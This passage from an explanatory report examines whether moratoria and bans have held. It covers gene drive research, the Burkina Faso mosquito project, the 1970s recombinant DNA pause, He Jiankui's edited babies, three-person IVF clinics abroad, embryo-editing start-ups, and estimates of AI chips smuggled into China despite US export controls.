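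Campaigners sought a moratorium from a second body, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), in October 2025. Its members include governments and conservation groups, and its resolutions influence conservationists but do not bind states. In 2016 its members had told its leadership not to endorse gene drive research until an assessment was complete, but that moratorium covered only IUCN's own support. At the 2025 congress they rejected a motion for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology instead, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reported. Even supporters did not treat the policy as permission to go ahead. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) welcomed it but called it "not a blanket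 endorsement of synthetic biology".

By 2026, debate under the biodiversity treaty had shifted from whether to halt releases to whether to keep monitoring the field. At talks in Nairobi that summer, Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new expert group, while Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed one, according to Sirinathsinghji and Lim's *CBD* (2026), written for the Third World Network. Negotiators sent the October conference in Yerevan an unfinished draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), which contained both a paragraph setting up the group and one declaring it unnecessary. They had also not agreed whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach.

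The Yerevan conference adopted a decision on synthetic biology, but the closing announcement, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists it among nearly 50 decisions without giving its terms. None of the options for the main text in the August draft would have stopped a release or mentioned gene drives by name, so any moratorium would have had to be added in the last two weeks of talks. The parties next meet in Ecuador in 2028.

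### Has anyone released one?

No one has reported releasing an engineered gene drive into the wild, and in November 2026 the work was still confined to laboratories. The treaty has no inspectors to look for a release, so confidence that none has happened rests mostly on the field being small. A few teams can build a drive that works in malaria mosquitoes, they publish their results, and campaigners follow them closely.

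Unlike a face search that an officer makes by phone, a secret gene drive release would be hard to hide for long if it worked. The inserted DNA would keep copying itself, and geneticists who sequence wild mosquitoes for other reasons could recognise it. A release that failed might leave no trace, but it would also matter least.

Researchers have released other modified mosquitoes in large numbers. The British company Oxitec releases male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their daughters before they become adults. The sons survive and pass the gene to half of their offspring, so the gene dies out unless the company keeps releasing more mosquitoes. Oxitec has used this method in Brazil and Florida against the species that spreads dengue, and in Djibouti, from 2024, against a malaria mosquito. Other programmes infect mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit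 dengue. It passes from mother to offspring and can spread through a wild population by itself, much as a gene drive does, but it is not genetically engineered, so a rule on engineered gene drives does not cover it.

Use of these substitutes has grown while gene drives have stayed indoors, but that growth is probably not leakage. Oxitec made its first open releases in 2009, in the Cayman Islands, and *Wolbachia* releases began in Australia in 2011, years before anybody had built a CRISPR gene drive. Both methods would very probably have expanded without the dispute over gene drives.

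### Burkina Faso

The best-known project that aims to release a gene drive is Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy. It began working with scientists in Burkina Faso in 2012 and planned to work up to a gene drive in stages. The early stages used modified mosquitoes without a drive, partly to learn how to do fieldwork and partly to let regulators and villagers get used to the idea.

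In July 2019, the team released several thousand sterile modified males in the village of Bana, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa. The team wanted to see how such males fared outdoors, not to reduce malaria. They survived less well and travelled less far than ordinary males.

The second strain could breed, but its males father mostly sons. Since only females bite, a population with fewer of them should spread less disease. This strain did not contain a drive either, so the gene should fade after a release. In 2025 national regulators approved a release of about 16,000 of these mosquitoes in another village, Souroukoudingan, which took place that August. Within two weeks, the government ordered the whole project to stop, sealed the buildings that housed the insects and announced that the remaining samples would be destroyed.

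By then the project had a risk assessment, permits from the national authorities and years of meetings with villagers. This met the requirements of decision 14/19, although the project's mosquitoes had no gene drives and so were not covered by the decision or by any proposed limit on gene drives. Burkina Faso still stopped the work, for reasons that had little to do with the biodiversity treaty. Its military rulers, who took power in 2022, had been restricting foreign-funded groups, and local campaigners had long attacked the project as a foreign experiment on Africans.

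Burkina Faso is the reverse of the face recognition cases in Austin and New Orleans, where the police found a way to do what the rule forbade. In Burkina Faso, opposition to gene drives helped to end permitted work that did not involve a gene drive, a loss that a leakage rate does not capture.

### Did the work move?

Researchers were already working in other African countries. Target Malaria had partners in Uganda and Ghana, and a separate programme in Tanzania, which also involves Imperial College, had built modified mosquitoes in a secure local laboratory. In late 2025, its scientists reported that these mosquitoes hampered malaria parasites taken from infected Tanzanians. The inserted genes cannot spread by themselves, but the scientists designed them so that a gene drive could spread them later.

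All of these programmes started before the shutdown, so their existence is not evidence that work moved out of Burkina Faso. There was leakage only if one of them grew faster because the Burkina Faso site closed. Money and scientists in London can move quickly, but much of the rest cannot, because a field site needs years of local mosquito counts, permits from national regulators, a secure insectary, and the agreement of villagers. Souroukoudingan's mosquito counts are of little use in Uganda, and its residents' agreement does not apply there.

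The leakage rate for gene drive releases is undefined because none happened in Burkina Faso before the shutdown and none has happened elsewhere since. Most of the fieldwork towards a release that Burkina Faso lost was probably lost for several years at least. By contrast, a police officer can email a photograph to the next town, which already has the equipment and can help within minutes.

### Why there has been no release

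The international norm is the weakest of the explanations, at least so far. Target Malaria had already chosen to work in stages before the 2018 decision, and the stage that precedes the gene drive did not reach a field until August 2025. Even without the treaty decisions, the consortium would almost certainly not have released a drive by the end of 2026. The treaty also cannot explain restraint in the United States, which has some of the leading laboratories but never joined.

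The defeat of the IUCN moratorium motion in October 2025 is further, weaker evidence. If the prospect of a moratorium had been holding teams back, one of them might then have applied for a release. A year later, the work was still in laboratories. But a year is short in this field, and the conditions of decision 14/19 still applied.

Technical unreadiness explains more, though how ready a drive must be depends on the purpose of the release. A 2018 cage experiment showed that a drive could wipe out a small captive population of mosquitoes, and a careless or malicious person with those mosquitoes could have released them. A team that wants to reduce malaria also needs a drive in the local strain of mosquito, evidence that resistance will not make it ineffective within a few seasons, and some idea of what happens to the animals that eat mosquitoes. The basic mechanism is far less reliable in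 mammals, so drives to remove invasive mice from islands are further off, and their absence from the wild is almost no evidence of restraint.

The few capable teams depend on a few funders. Building a drive is not very hard for a trained geneticist. A graduate student and his supervisor in California made one of the first CRISPR drives, in fruit flies, and published it in 2015. Raising malaria mosquitoes in a secure laboratory for a decade is much more expensive, and a handful of organisations pay for most of it. In 2017, sponsors of the research, including the Gates Foundation, committed in published principles to safety, openness and engagement with the public. A funder that can stop paying has more power over a laboratory than a treaty body that can only call upon its government. The need for long-term funding is therefore something like a chokepoint, though not a material one.

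Local consent requirements have stopped work more visibly than anything else, if consent includes the national government's. But each requirement applies in only one place, and Burkina Faso's worked only because the team asked for permission and operated openly. Such a requirement would not stop someone who did not ask.

A ban on an organism that spreads by itself can fail quickly when people have a strong motive to release it and can get hold of it, as happened in New Zealand. In July 1997, the government refused to approve a virus that kills rabbits, which farmers wanted because rabbits were ruining their pasture. By late August, less than two months after the refusal, the virus was in the country. Farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it with home-made mixtures of infected rabbit organs, and the government soon made its use legal.

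No one is yet in those farmers' position with gene drives. The people who would benefit most from a drive against malaria mosquitoes cannot make one, and the teams able to make one have reasons to wait for permission. A drive against a farm pest would change this if it worked well in the field, because a grower could then carry insects across a border and, by the arithmetic above, would not need many.

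## Has the line against gene-edited babies held?

In heritable genome editing, a scientist changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo, then uses that cell or embryo to start a pregnancy. The child can carry the change in every cell, including those that later make eggs or sperm, and so can pass it on. Only one scientist, He Jiankui, has announced that he did this, in China in 2018. The norm he broke drew on a pause that biologists had imposed on themselves more than forty years earlier.

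### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Berg and ten other American researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses into them.

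The request had no legal force, but no breach has been documented. The halt lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, made these precautions a condition of its grants.

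Most of the people who asked for this pause would otherwise have done the experiments themselves, and they asked for a short delay ending with a meeting. It was a shallow agreement, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, then tried a halt of its own. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the moderately risky class of experiments, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July 1976, the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on that class of work, which it later extended. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied and carried on with less risky experiments. A board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil company, spent months questioning scientists. It recommended letting the work go ahead with some precautions beyond those of the NIH, and the council made this law in February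 1977. The halt had lasted about seven months, like the first one, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The rules that replaced the pause leaked a little. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria, which the NIH rules allowed only in the most secure kind of laboratory. The team moved the work to Porton Down, a British military research site, but found there that rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech, a young company in California, built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and succeeded first. Neither team broke a rule, and Porton Down was as secure as the rules required.

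### The embryo in the dish and the embryo in the womb

Laws and guidelines usually distinguish between editing eggs, sperm or embryos only for laboratory research and transferring an edited embryo to a uterus. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) calls the first germline genome editing and the second heritable genome editing.

The reason for treating laboratory editing of embryos differently from editing to start a pregnancy is that a laboratory mistake harms no child. In many countries researchers must destroy embryos edited for research within 14 days. A mistake in an embryo used to start a pregnancy affects a person who did not agree to the editing and may pass the mistake on. Laboratory work is also the only way to find out whether editing could ever be safe enough, so banning both would make that question impossible to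 answer. People who believe that an embryo has the moral standing of a person reject this distinction, and some countries forbid both.

The line once seemed likely to be drawn earlier, at editing human embryos at all. In 2015, Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China edited a gene behind the blood disease β-thalassemia in embryos that fertility clinics had discarded because they could not develop. Zou and colleagues recount that the journals Nature and Science rejected the paper, and that the chairman of an American biotechnology company co-wrote an article titled "Don't edit the human germ line". Within five years, researchers had published more than ten similar papers, and the controversy had died away in many countries. The informal taboo on editing embryos lasted only a few years, but the taboo on using edited embryos for a pregnancy survived.

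That leaves the second line with little physical protection. A laboratory that has edited an embryo well needs only an embryo transfer, which fertility clinics perform every day, to cross it.

### The rules on starting a pregnancy

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing in December 2015. Its organising committee supported laboratory research but held that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed to the practice. The committee set no end date for this moratorium and, unlike the scientists of 1974, did not name a meeting at which to decide whether the conditions had been met.

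National rules are more definite. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) collects the laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties of 106 countries.

| Policy in 2020 | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 countries | 19 countries |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
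| No rule, or no clear rule | 31 | 72 |

Two of the four researchers worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing. In the center's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, they argued that a global treaty could be within reach because so many countries already agreed.

The count of 75 overstates the number of bans in law, because it includes guidelines. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had bans in legislation and four, including China, India and Japan, had bans only in guidelines, which are easier to amend and harder to enforce. The firmest rules are in Europe. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, quoted in Hildt's *Human Germline Interventions* (2016), allows changes to the human genome only for medical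 purposes and rules out any intended to alter the genome of descendants. Most countries in the European Union have ratified it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), and Germany, Canada and Australia have their own statutes. The United Kingdom, the United States and China are outside the convention.

The American rule is a clause in the annual budget. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines, to spend money to acknowledge any application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable change. An ordinary trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The clause treats applications for these embryo trials as never received, so the 30 days never start.

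The clause lapses with each budget unless Congress repeats it. In 2019, a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back within weeks. The clause also does not cover laboratory research. An older budget rule bars federal money for research that destroys embryos, but scientists with private money can legally edit embryos in much of the country.

### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Fertility clinics can already prevent infection from the father by washing his sperm, so the edit offered the children only some protection against catching HIV later in life. It may not have offered even that, because his own data showed that the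 edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and that one of the resulting twin girls still had a working copy of the gene.

He Jiankui meant to make his work public, but MIT Technology Review reported on it first, on November 25, 2018, using documents his team had filed in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. The Associated Press, to which he had given access in advance, published its story the next day, just before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong, and he announced the births in online videos. A third child, whose father was also in the trial, was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known or suspected for months what he was doing, and none of them alerted the authorities.

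The one known breach therefore became public because the person responsible wanted credit for it. A clinic that wanted only the fee would have no reason to file a registry entry or call a reporter. The edit would also be hard to detect, because it sits in one family, whereas a working gene drive changes a whole population of insects. Nobody would find it without reading the child's DNA and knowing roughly where to look. Someone may have repeated the experiment in secret since, although there is no evidence of it.

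In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China's 2003 guidelines on embryo research already prohibited what he had done, but as Zou and colleagues point out, breaking them carried no specific criminal charge, so prosecutors used a law against unlicensed doctors. In 2020, China added an article on human genome and embryo research to its Civil Code and then made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo in a person or an animal, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

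So one breach made the law much stricter in the country where it happened, while the scientific norm loosened slightly. After condemning He, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries responded in Nature with a call for a moratorium, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reported. Two years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

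The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov also said he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues note that he has not done so because the Russian authorities have not approved it. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines were more encouraging than those of other countries. But participants at a meeting in Pretoria in November 2026 were still debating whether the country should allow heritable editing.

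### What happened to three-person IVF

Eight years without a second announced case might mean the rules work, or that the technique is not yet worth selling. A related procedure helps distinguish between these explanations, because it is ready enough to sell and the same American budget clause blocks it.

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother. Some mutations in it cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, an embryologist moves the nucleus, which holds almost all the DNA, from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own nucleus has been removed. This can also be done just after fertilisation. The child then has DNA from three people, hence the popular name "three-person IVF". The donor's share is tiny, but a girl can pass it on, so American law treats it as a heritable change.

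John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, has worked around restrictions on this kind of procedure at least twice. In 2001, the FDA told American clinics that they needed its permission for treatments that mixed DNA from two women's eggs. Zhang then took part in an attempt in China to treat an infertile woman. The pregnancy was lost in 2003, and China banned the technique. The Scientist's *Details of first three parent IVF revealed* reports that in 2016 a Jordanian couple had the first baby conceived through a transfer of this kind. The woman carried a mitochondrial disease, and the couple had already had children with severe genetic disorders, according to BioEdge's *Baby born from three parent technique*. Zhang's team had made the embryo in New York and taken it to Mexico to start the pregnancy. Zhang said Mexico had no rules on the procedure.

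The FDA responded mildly. Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* reports that Zhang had asked to run a trial, the agency had refused, and he had promised not to perform the procedure again without permission. He kept advertising it through a company called Darwin Life, now to older women who wanted to conceive. On August 4, 2017, the agency ordered him to stop and told him that exporting the embryo had also been illegal. He took down the company's website, and by the following year he was working with a clinic in Kyiv.

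That clinic's director, Valery Zukin, had been using the technique to treat infertility in women without mitochondrial disease. In October 2016, BioEdge's *Ethics ignored in ‘3-person embryo’ technique* reported that two of his patients were 20 weeks pregnant. He said that ethics committees had approved the work, which independent scientists had not yet reviewed. Clinics in Greece and Cyprus also advertised the procedure, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In November 2026, the medical news outlet STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation were routinely offering it to foreign patients.

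The United Kingdom took the opposite course and legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease and only with the regulator's approval for each patient. By 2025, 22 women had undergone the procedure and eight children had been born. Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique* described them as healthy.

The leakage rate can't be calculated, because nobody counts the procedures done abroad or knows how many American clinics would have performed. It is easier to see who gets the procedure. Women who carry mitochondrial disease have the best medical reason for it but mostly still can't get it, while clinics sell it to a much larger group for whom the benefit is doubtful. In 2019, doctors at a Ukrainian clinic found that it did not raise the chances of a baby for women aged 37 and over (Center for Genetics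 and Society, *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*, 2019), but the clinics kept selling it.

In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh (2026) argues that newer studies show mitochondrial replacement can help women with poor eggs and repeated IVF failures, and that American barriers harm them and the children they might have had. A July 2026 Nature article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, called the benefit unproven in rigorous trials. Both may be right, and only a controlled trial could settle whether the treatment helps. The budget clause stops the FDA, the regulator most able to demand a good trial, from accepting an application.

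The American rule clearly caused the trip to Mexico. But Zukin's two patients must have become pregnant around May or June 2016, months before Zhang announced the birth in September, so Zukin was not copying the Mexican case. Infertile couples would probably have created a market in Kyiv even if the FDA had been free to approve trials. A fair guess is that American law moved a few cases and a few doctors abroad, and that most of the growth came from demand that no American rule could affect.

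### New money and a new moratorium

In May 2025, three organisations that represent the makers and researchers of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Under the proposal, set out in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), governments would strengthen their bans, funders and universities would deny money and recognition to anyone who went ahead, and suppliers would restrict access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, as BioNews reported in *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

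The last of those measures would be hard to carry out. Editing an embryo takes a microscope, fine needles and molecules that laboratories order every day for research that nobody wants to stop. Money and recognition are better targets, because He Jiankui wanted recognition and a company needs investors.

Investors were already interested. In August 2025, Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had briefly been He's partner, and the biologist Eriona Hysolli announced a company called the Manhattan Project, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics. Tie told NPR that they planned to test editing in mice, then primates, then human cells and finally human embryos (*The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*). The same story described another company, Bootstrap Bio, whose chief executive wants to go beyond preventing illness. It also reported talk of working in Próspera, a lightly regulated city on a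 Honduran island. Lucas Harrington, a San Francisco investor, told NPR that he was considering a company of his own, and by November he had one, called Preventive.

Preventive reportedly looked for a country in which it could legally start pregnancies, among them the United Arab Emirates, because the FDA cannot consider a trial. *Build-A-Baby*, an article in the University of Southern California magazine Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, repeats the report along with Harrington's reply that the work is still preclinical. If the report is right, the company was looking for a country that would allow the work before it had a product. That month, the three organisations behind the moratorium restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* and asked governments to cooperate against medical tourism.

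Tie told Endpoints News that Manhattan Genomics stopped work at the end of 2025, although Undark (2026) dates the closure to March 2026. Tie blamed a conflict between the founders. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, an openly hostile account from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Hysolli said the dispute was about an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, and that Tie called this a matter of corporate governance. On March 19, 2026, Tie launched Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. In September, it was testing its methods on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

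Tie hopes to stay in the country by using "right to try" laws to get past the budget clause. The federal version, from 2018, lets patients with life-threatening diseases take some experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, and several states have passed broader ones. Tie would also like to offer mitochondrial replacement this way. But the federal law covers only drugs that have completed a first safety trial and that the FDA is still overseeing, which the clause makes impossible for an edited embryo. A state can promise not to punish a doctor, but it cannot cancel federal law. A state law could still matter if federal officials chose not to act, much as they have mostly tolerated cannabis shops in states that license them. In Congress, Representative Diana Harshbarger has proposed a wider federal law for therapies tailored to a single patient. However, *The Right to Try for Individualized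 Treatments Act*, a paper from her office, makes the case for people who are already ill, and an embryo made to order is not a patient of that kind.

### Better tools

The technical objection to editing embryos weakened in June 2026. Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and embryos often repair the cut badly. Dieter Egli of Columbia University had earlier found that embryos cut this way could lose large pieces of a chromosome or all of it. Base editing chemically changes one DNA letter into another without the full cut. On June 1, Egli's team reported using it in human embryos on PCSK9, a gene that regulates cholesterol, and on the HBG genes, which control a form of haemoglobin made before birth. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026), a favourable account, emphasises that the method worked without chromosomal abnormalities or large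 deletions.

Some of the edited embryos were still mosaics, in which some cells carry the edit and others do not, so a test on a few cells could mislead a clinic about the rest of the child. Egli's team plans to work on this with money from Nucleus Genomics, a DNA-testing company whose chief clinical officer is a co-author, according to Zimmer (2026). Because the federal government does not fund such research, companies with a commercial interest in the results are the most likely to pay for it. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes Alexis Komor, a base-editing researcher who was not involved, as saying "the cat's out of the bag".

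### Who would need it?

The founders' best case starts with families. Tie argues that parents who carry diseases with no cure, and no prospect of one for decades, should have the choice to edit. Hysolli adds that if a safe tool can stop a mutation from being passed down, declining to use it needs justifying too. The founders also argue that because demand exists, it is better to work openly and under review than to leave the field to someone like He. The history of mitochondrial replacement supports them on that point, since the forbidden procedure ended up in clinics with the least oversight.

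Opponents reply that almost nobody needs embryo editing, because clinics can already test IVF embryos and transfer a healthy one. The arithmetic mostly supports them. When both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, as with cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. If one parent has a single copy of a mutation that causes a dominant disease, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Only rare couples, such as two parents with the same recessive disease, can expect every embryo to be affected.

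But many couples don't get five embryos. With two, the chances of having none to transfer rise to 6 percent and 25 percent. Nathan Treff of Nucleus Genomics argues that editing would let patients use embryos they now discard. That is a real benefit for a woman of 40 who has two embryos and will not get more. It has to be weighed against a risk to the child that nobody can measure in advance, because some harms might appear only after birth or in the next generation. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, objects to start-ups moving fast in this business because when they break things, "the things you are breaking are babies".

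The moratorium's supporters want safety data from several generations of monkeys before anyone tries to create a gene-edited baby. A macaque takes about four years to reach breeding age, so that condition alone could take up most of the proposed ten years. In August 2026, 15 months after the first call for a ten-year moratorium, Smith and Hunt (2026) called for a halt of at least the next ten years in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. If supporters keep postponing the end date, the moratorium is hard to tell from a ban, which may suit some of them but gives a company little reason to wait.

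Opponents also doubt that embryo editing would be limited to disease. Françoise Baylis, the bioethicist who led the survey of national policies, sees the new companies as a continuation of eugenics. Tie says Origin will edit only for severe, well-understood diseases. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she said the technology was not ready for it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen* excerpts the interview.

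Here the history of mitochondrial replacement supports the opponents. The couple who had a baby this way in 2016 were trying to avoid a disease, but within about a year Zhang was advertising the procedure to older women with no disease, a much larger group. Inherited disease is a small market for embryo editing too. An edit to PCSK9 might lower the lifetime risk of heart disease, which would appeal to almost anyone already using IVF, and the clinics that sell mitochondrial replacement to foreigners have the embryologists and equipment to provide it.

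## How much has got past export controls on AI chips?

Governments can restrict advanced AI chips more easily than the materials and equipment for editing embryos, which ordinary suppliers sell, because the chips come from far fewer companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Since October 2022, the US government has used its leverage over such companies to limit how much computing power China can get.

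The controls apply to sellers, who need an American licence to send a restricted chip to China from anywhere in the world. Chinese law allows the same chip to be sold inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. American prosecutors therefore mostly cannot reach the Chinese buyers, who have the most to gain from a breach.

### Chips and the machines that make them

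A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, so the United States also restricts exports of chipmaking machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. A handful of American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply most of the other specialised equipment. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips on older machines, but each chip takes more steps and they have to discard more of them.

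Both AI chips and the lithography machines used to make them are chokepoints, but chips are much harder to guard because companies in most countries lawfully buy them by the thousand. An advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus, costs more than $100 million and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, so it would be hard to hide and of little use if stolen. This partly explains why the known smuggling cases involve chips.

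### How the rules changed

In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China any chip above certain performance limits, or the equipment to make such chips. A year later it tightened the rules, adding more types of chipmaking machine and extending the machine rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

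Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip designed to stay within the limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the US Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too. The US lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the raw performance of the H20. A rule followed on January 15, 2026, and officials now review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming a denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The seller must certify that American buyers still have enough chips, have a third party in the United States test the shipment, and check who will use the chips, including remote users. Since the chips enter the country for testing, they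 would presumably incur a new 25 percent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, because no chip crossed China's border. A rule that took effect on November 19 narrowed this opening. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). Data centres that share work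 over a network count as one towards the threshold.

Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, including that scheme's control on model weights.

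### How to estimate a hidden trade

Smugglers do not report their sales, so an estimate has to start from the known part of the trade and work out how large the rest might be. The two best-known estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of sellers, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

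*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modelled both small traders who buy from resellers in third countries and larger cloud companies that buy directly from the manufacturers and pass on some of the chips. They took the number of companies and the size of their orders from news reports where they could. As a rough check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though the researchers call this data patchy and likely unreliable.

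Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, using evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of chips reaching buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so either kind of evidence can produce an estimate of the same total. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total performance as the chips being counted.

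Epoch AI first added up the known cases from indictments and investigative reporting, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for cases that nobody has found. The result depends heavily on that last adjustment. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really arrived. The total would be about 190,000 if journalists and prosecutors had found 80 percent of the trade, 600,000 if they had found a quarter, and 1.5 million if they had found a tenth. Epoch AI's full model gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

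Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate, about 25 percent, is based mostly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, in which authorities detect perhaps a quarter to a third of cases. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the range is still very wide, and the study gives it inconsistently, as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

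For the second step, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chip sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it estimated 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total is about 146,000. The full model gives a higher total because it allows for a few very large sellers. For the whole period through 2025, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

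Epoch AI then combined the two results into its headline estimate, a median of 660,000 with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also compared its numbers with those of CNAS and of an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
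| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates share sources, which weakens the support their agreement provides. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and their volumes from CNAS. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's two methods also share some cases, so errors in one may well appear in the other. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a final range narrower than either one's own, which would be justified only if their errors were largely independent.

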